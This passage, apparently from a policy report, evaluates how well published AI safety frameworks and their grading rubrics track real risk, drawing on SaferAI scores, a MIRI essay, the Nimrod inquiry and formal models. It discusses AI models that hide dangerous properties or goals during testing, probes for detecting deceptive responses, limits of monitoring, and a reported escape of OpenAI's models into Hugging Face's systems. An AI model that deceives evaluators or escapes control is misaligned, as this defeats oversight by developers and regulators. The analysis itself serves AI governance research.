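| Risk analysis and evaluation | 31.6% | 32.2% | 23.0% | 22.4% | 20.6% | 17.2% |
| Risk treatment | 35.6% | 34.2% | 24.2% | 21.0% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Risk governance | 37.2% | 33.6% | 27.0% | 20.0% | 18.8% | 19.6% |

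OpenAI comes first in two of the four cases and Anthropic in the other two. OpenAI moves ahead once risk analysis counts for more than about 34%, which isn't an extreme weight. But its leads are well under a point, and so is much of the difference under equal weights. Given how much two careful graders might differ, it makes more sense to call the two companies tied.

Their lead over everyone else is much more secure. G42 would overtake OpenAI only if governance counted for more than about 81% of the total. Magic, Naver and Cohere take the bottom three places in all four cases. The order of the companies in between is less stable. xAI comes sixth if risk identification has the extra weight and ninth if governance does, so its eighth place depends heavily on SaferAI's choice of weights.

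These tests change only the weights of the four dimensions. Also changing the weights within a dimension, for example by giving a third of the risk analysis weight to a promise to pause, could shift the companies' results further.

### UC Berkeley's assessment

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley published a separate assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), they found that the four companies followed high-priority practices for general-purpose AI to varying degrees. The researchers called for stronger documentation and controls in areas including risk assessment and the management of models after release.

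The practices probably come from the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which adapts two general standards to the problems of companies that build large models. The standards are the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on managing risk from AI.

SaferAI's results are consistent with both weak areas. The same four companies score between 21% and 28% on risk analysis. On continued monitoring, which includes repeating tests and checking that safeguards still work, Anthropic scores 51%, OpenAI 39%, and Meta and Google DeepMind 24% each. The match is approximate because SaferAI's monitoring criteria also cover tests before release.

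The agreement is some evidence for the findings, since a different team reached it. But both teams started from general risk management, so they would probably notice the same omissions. If companies need practices that no older industry has, neither assessment is likely to show it. eWeek also reports no ratings for the individual companies, and "varying levels of alignment" could describe almost any ranking of the four.

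### Whether the grades still apply

The score at the top of the table is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer in force. Stelling and colleagues discuss version 3 but don't score it.

Losing the promise to pause could by itself lower Anthropic's score by about as much as its lead over OpenAI. The new score would also depend on whether the grader counted the compliance document, so it is unclear which company would come first today.

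| Company | Text that SaferAI graded | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Replaced, and substantially rewritten |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Still in force, with a revision planned and a second document for regulators |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Replaced by version 3.1 |

Google DeepMind's score is probably more current than Anthropic's, because version 3.1 adds earlier thresholds to the existing framework rather than replacing it. Meta's score may be out of date too. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with an explicit commitment to stop development if it can't reduce a model's risk enough. But eWeek reports that by summer 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index had concluded that Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened or removed an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally.

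That index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seems to be the closest thing to a regrading. Its reviewers considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they could take account of Anthropic's third version and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. Anthropic came first in five of the index's six areas, including safety frameworks, and OpenAI came first in the sixth, risk assessment. Anthropic evidently kept its place with this panel after the rewrite. But the reviewers gave the whole safety frameworks area one letter grade and looked at more than the frameworks themselves, so their grade can't replace 65 separate scores for the new text. The index's overall grades also cover current harms and work on preventing loss of control.

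The list of frameworks is also growing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) sets out an approach for models whose weights anyone can download. Its contributors come from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, which was one of the six companies without a framework in SaferAI's first version. Three Z.AI staff contributed, but the jointly written document may not be binding company policy. A grader would have to establish whether it is before adding a thirteenth row to the table.

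## Whether good procedure shows that a framework is adequate to the risk

A framework is adequate if following it would keep risk acceptable. Most grading criteria instead measure whether the framework describes the procedures a careful company would have, which is easier to see. A company could have all of these procedures and still rely on a filter that skilled attackers can beat.

Stelling and colleagues score whether procedures are present, not how good they are. They suggest that the typical company could become substantially safer by copying its peers' best provisions, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Nobody seems to have tested that assumption for AI. Alaga and colleagues do include adequacy in their rubric. They call their credibility criterion an "objective measure", but they don't tell graders how to measure it and offer only indicators that depend largely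 on judgment.

### The estimates that frameworks leave out

In 2025, Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer argued in the MIRI essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that companies' published procedures came nowhere near showing that risk was acceptable. (They don't claim to speak for all of MIRI.) They think a framework should estimate the total risk that a company's approach poses to society, and that the company should stop if the risk exceeds the benefits. To do that, it has to answer four questions:

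- How likely is the company to overlook a kind of dangerous capability altogether?
- How likely is it to miss such a capability when a model has it?
- How likely is it that no adequate safeguard will be available?
- How much risk remains once all the safeguards are in place?

Suppose a new model has a dangerous capability. To use invented numbers, there is a 5% chance that the company never thought of that kind of danger, a 10% chance that its tests miss it, and a 20% chance that its safeguards don't work. If these chances are independent, the danger gets through about 32% of the time. A framework that describes all three steps in detail would score well whether the true figure was 32% or 2%.

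The essay reviews the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in early 2025, and finds that none had a process for producing such probabilities. It compares the companies to people crossing a minefield. Most of the frameworks are meant to avoid the mines the company can already detect, and some describe research that would detect more, but almost nothing in them protects against mines that nobody can detect yet.

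In its framework, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left out carried substantial risk. But it left out highly persuasive models because it didn't understand them well enough, which is no reason to think the risk is small. Meta considered a scenario only if it could trace and simulate a path to catastrophe. Failing to find a path is some evidence that none exists, but Meta treated it as conclusive.

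xAI's draft described safeguards as adequate "only if" its model's benchmark scores stayed within set limits. Read literally, this makes good scores necessary for safety but not sufficient. Someone who takes a framework's high grade as proof that it is adequate makes the same mistake.

The essay also objects that the frameworks barely allow for tests that miss a danger. OpenAI's framework let the company investigate and overrule a false alarm, but gave it no way to notice when a test had missed something. Companies have since done somewhat better on this point. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold. At least four of the five texts the essay discusses are also out of date.

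The writers expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, so probably no framework from a company still trying to build it would satisfy them. They reply that the same gaps should trouble people with milder worries, which seems right. A bigger weakness is that they infer poor risk management from what public documents omit, so they could be wrong about a company that keeps its estimates private.

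Adding what they ask for to a rubric would not solve the problem either. They suggest that even a rough estimate, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe through routes nobody has anticipated, would be better than none, but a company could write 0.5% and get the same mark. The number becomes useful when someone can ask how the company arrived at it and knows enough to challenge the answer.

### What tests of behavior can support

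A company may run every test it promised and still not learn whether its model is dangerous. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares a model that hides a dangerous property during testing with one that never had it. Both produce the same test results, so more tests of the same kind won't distinguish them.

Tests of behavior can show that a model has a capability, because the capability appears in its output. They can also measure bias or resistance to specified kinds of error. They are much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden goals or would never deceive its users. A safety claim may be true and still be what Seth and Sankarapu call "fragile", meaning that an independent party can't reproduce the check or that the claim goes beyond what its evidence can support.

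One review of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments concluded that they increasingly presuppose claims that risk is low. That seems overstated for California, since SB 53 requires a company to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, not to prove that the risk is low. Companies make such claims anyway, as Anthropic did about undetected misalignment in its August risk report.

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the models as well. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In experiments they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe would flag about 100 honest responses for each deceptive one it caught, and someone would have to check them all.

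Evaluators would therefore combine probes with two other checks. They would alter parts of the model's internal activity to see whether the behavior in question changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. Agreement among all three would be stronger evidence than any one result, though a company could still train a model to pass them all. The simpler checks are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but evaluators cannot yet run the full set securely on the largest models.

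A grader can apply this distinction to a framework's promises. If a company promises to test whether its model can help make a pathogen, a positive result could provide the evidence the company needs. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the model may not have shown its full ability. A company that promises to test whether its model has hidden goals is promising more than current tests can deliver, however carefully it runs them.

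### Why paperwork can satisfy a standard and leave the risk high

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a formal model to show how a company could rationally do only the paperwork. In the model, an AI company sells a product to a business and decides how open to be to outside checking and how much to spend on preventing harm. The business buys only if the company's openness reaches a fixed minimum, and a regulator can penalize the company for harm only if there is evidence.

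Being more open than the minimum wins the company no extra sales and makes penalties more likely, so it does only the minimum. It spends on preventing harm only as long as this saves more in expected penalties than it costs. Customers who can't easily switch suppliers have little use for evidence of problems, so they don't look hard for it. When customers find less evidence, the company expects fewer penalties and spends less on prevention.

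In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the company does nothing.

| Setting | Openness to checking | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | The required minimum | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | The required minimum | 27% |
| Switching is easier, with independent audits | The required minimum | 0% |

A grader who looked only at the company's openness would give it the same mark in all three settings. Most of the reduction in harm comes from the audits. With these numbers, audits less than half as strong as those in the last row would remove the harm even if switching stayed hard.

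The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on the assumption that a company gains nothing by exceeding the minimum. Real AI companies can gain recruits and goodwill, and their SaferAI scores differ widely, so they don't all stop at the same point. In another respect the model is too optimistic. The customers in it suffer the harm themselves and so have a reason to watch for it, whereas most victims of a biological attack would not be the AI company's customers.

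Burnat and Davidson also warn that audits can turn into paperwork, because auditors and the companies they audit may both benefit from looking rigorous. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued more broadly in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits are rituals that can produce comfort without much knowledge. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke described "fantasy documents", plans for disasters such as huge oil spills that reassured the public even though the organizations behind them had little relevant experience. Safety frameworks carry a similar risk, since no company has ever had to manage the catastrophes they describe.

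### Safety paperwork in older industries

A British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board were killed.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said that the manufacturer had spent four years on the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. The staff who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. The safety case had failed to properly resolve 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

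The Nimrod safety case might have scored well on a checklist. The company that knew the design had written it, and a separate firm, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Yet the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

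So the method could have worked if people had used it properly. A grader who read the body of the document and counted the unresolved risks might have seen the problem. But Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The closest evidence on how often good paperwork goes with good safety comes from research on safety management systems, which are companies' organized processes for finding and controlling risks. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems* reports that several studies found significantly lower accident rates at organizations with certified systems. Few of the studies were of high quality, and their findings differed on which parts of a system mattered most. Studies based on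 staff perceptions commonly identified management commitment and communication about safety as important, and both are hard to judge from a policy document.

More recently, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, found promising evidence that certification under a common workplace safety standard helps distinguish safer workplaces. This may be partly because safer companies are more likely to seek certification. That would matter to a company deciding whether to adopt the standard, but less to a grader, who only wants to know which companies are safer.

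The findings apply only partly to AI frameworks. Certification normally involves an auditor visiting the company, not just reading its policy. Workplace accidents are also common enough to count, yet the International Transport Forum's *Safety Management Systems* reports that missing statistics make the benefits hard to demonstrate. A low rate of ordinary accidents is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, since a factory can have very few falls and cuts and still be at risk of an explosion.

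Companies with similar documents can also behave very differently. A witness told Canada's parliament that a management system works only as well as the safety culture behind it (openparliament.ca). In Australia, several recent aviation investigations found significant problems in how operators used their safety management systems. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has begun studying why in its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*.

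### How much a pass or a fail should change a reader's mind

Suppose 100 companies have frameworks, and 20 of them are adequate. Suppose also that a test of procedure passes 90% of the adequate frameworks and 60% of the others.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Inadequate | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Before the test, a framework has a 20% chance of being adequate. If it passes, the chance rises only to 27% (18 in 66), because so many inadequate frameworks also pass. If it fails, the chance falls to 6% (2 in 34), because few adequate frameworks fail.

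These numbers are invented, and the result changes a lot with the kind of test. All the versions below start from the same 20 adequate frameworks.

| Test | Adequate ones that pass | Inadequate ones that pass | Chance of adequacy after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original test | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| The same test, once companies write to it | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
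| A very demanding test of procedure | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| A test of whether the safeguards work | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

If every company copied a good template, such as the one METR published, every document would improve, but adequate and inadequate frameworks might pass the rubric equally often. The grade would then give no information about whether a framework is adequate.

The SaferAI study sets an aspirational standard, so it probably resembles the demanding test more than the original one. If even an adequate framework would usually miss that standard, a low score is weaker evidence of danger than it would be in the original test. A score of 80% would be much more reassuring, unless the developer had simply copied the criteria.

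### Why procedure still deserves a grade

Grading procedure can help identify inadequate frameworks even if good procedure isn't enough to make a framework adequate. A company that never looks for a danger can avoid it only by luck, and a company with nobody authorized to stop a release probably won't stop one. Stelling and colleagues argue that a low score means a framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. The company may be managing risk better in private, but it has given outsiders no reason to think so.

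Written commitments also help people notice failures, as with Anthropic's missed testing deadline. Even when a tool is faulty, as METR found with Anthropic's internal monitoring, a written commitment gives evaluators something to test and the public a reason to ask about the result. This works best when the commitment is specific, because a company that promised only "appropriate" monitoring can say it never promised anything better.

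How people use the grade also matters. A regulator choosing which companies to inspect could sensibly start with those that fail a test of procedure, but it shouldn't exempt a company from inspection for passing.

### Evidence that could bring grades closer to the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain. It says there is too little evidence about how well safeguards reduce risk in real conditions, and no established way to check before release whether a developer is right to judge a risk acceptable. Safety cases, numerical estimates and incident records could each supply some of what is missing.

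A safety case for an AI model can argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Larkfield, the invented company whose filters must block 95% of harmful requests, might argue as follows:

1. **Claim.** For the next six months, the chance that someone uses the model in a biological attack stays below the company's limit.
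2. **Argument.** The model could help a trained biologist, but filters and account bans would stop that person before they had learned enough.
3. **Evidence.** Forty biologists each spent two weeks trying to get a usable plan, with as many accounts as they liked. One succeeded.
4. **Assumptions.** Real attackers are no better than the testers, and nobody steals the model's weights.

A critic can now dispute each step. One success in 40 might be too many, two weeks might be too short, and thieves might get the weights. Larkfield's original promise to block 95% of requests gave critics no such steps to dispute, because Larkfield didn't explain why 95% would be enough.

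Seth and Sankarapu accept safety cases for claims that behavioral tests can support, but not for the claim that a model has no hidden goals. They point out that aircraft fail in well-understood ways, within limits set by physics, and that advanced AI doesn't. Arguments that rely on safeguards are therefore easier to support at present than arguments that rely on a model's good intentions, provided the safeguards would work whatever the model intends.

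Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" after Nimrod, but wants organizations to call them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming the system is safe. He thinks they should be short and that the people who run the system should help write them. In his speech, he also repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York University, that organizations often lack someone with the skill to challenge the argument. Graders could check all of this, but they would have to read the safety case itself, because a framework earns credit for promising one before anyone has written it.

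Numerical estimates would help most where someone can compare them with results. If Larkfield predicts that one expert in 40 will get past its filters, an outside team can test this by having 40 experts try. If 10 succeed, the estimate is wrong, and any conclusion that depends on it loses that support. The MIRI essay lists the reliability of safeguards and the rate at which tests miss dangers among the things companies should estimate, and outsiders could check both in this way.

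Incident records would show how safeguards perform outside a test, but a record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. A company with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a company with a 5% annual risk has a 60% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favor the safer company by only about three to two, the same ratio by which a pass on the original test of procedure favors an adequate framework.

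Near misses are more useful because there are more of them. The MIRI essay describes how oil companies investigate them to find dangers that nobody had formally recorded, which managers must then either reduce or explicitly accept. An AI company could learn in the same way from the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems. If Larkfield's safety case assumed that staff would notice any escape within an hour, and its records showed five escapes that went unnoticed for a day, a grader would have good reason to reject the argument.

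Incident records depend on honest reporting. Burnat and Davidson find that a duty to report incidents encourages prevention only to the extent that usable reports reach a regulator who acts on them. Raw counts can also mislead, because a company with better monitoring will find more incidents. A grader would learn more from how quickly a company noticed each incident and what it changed afterwards.
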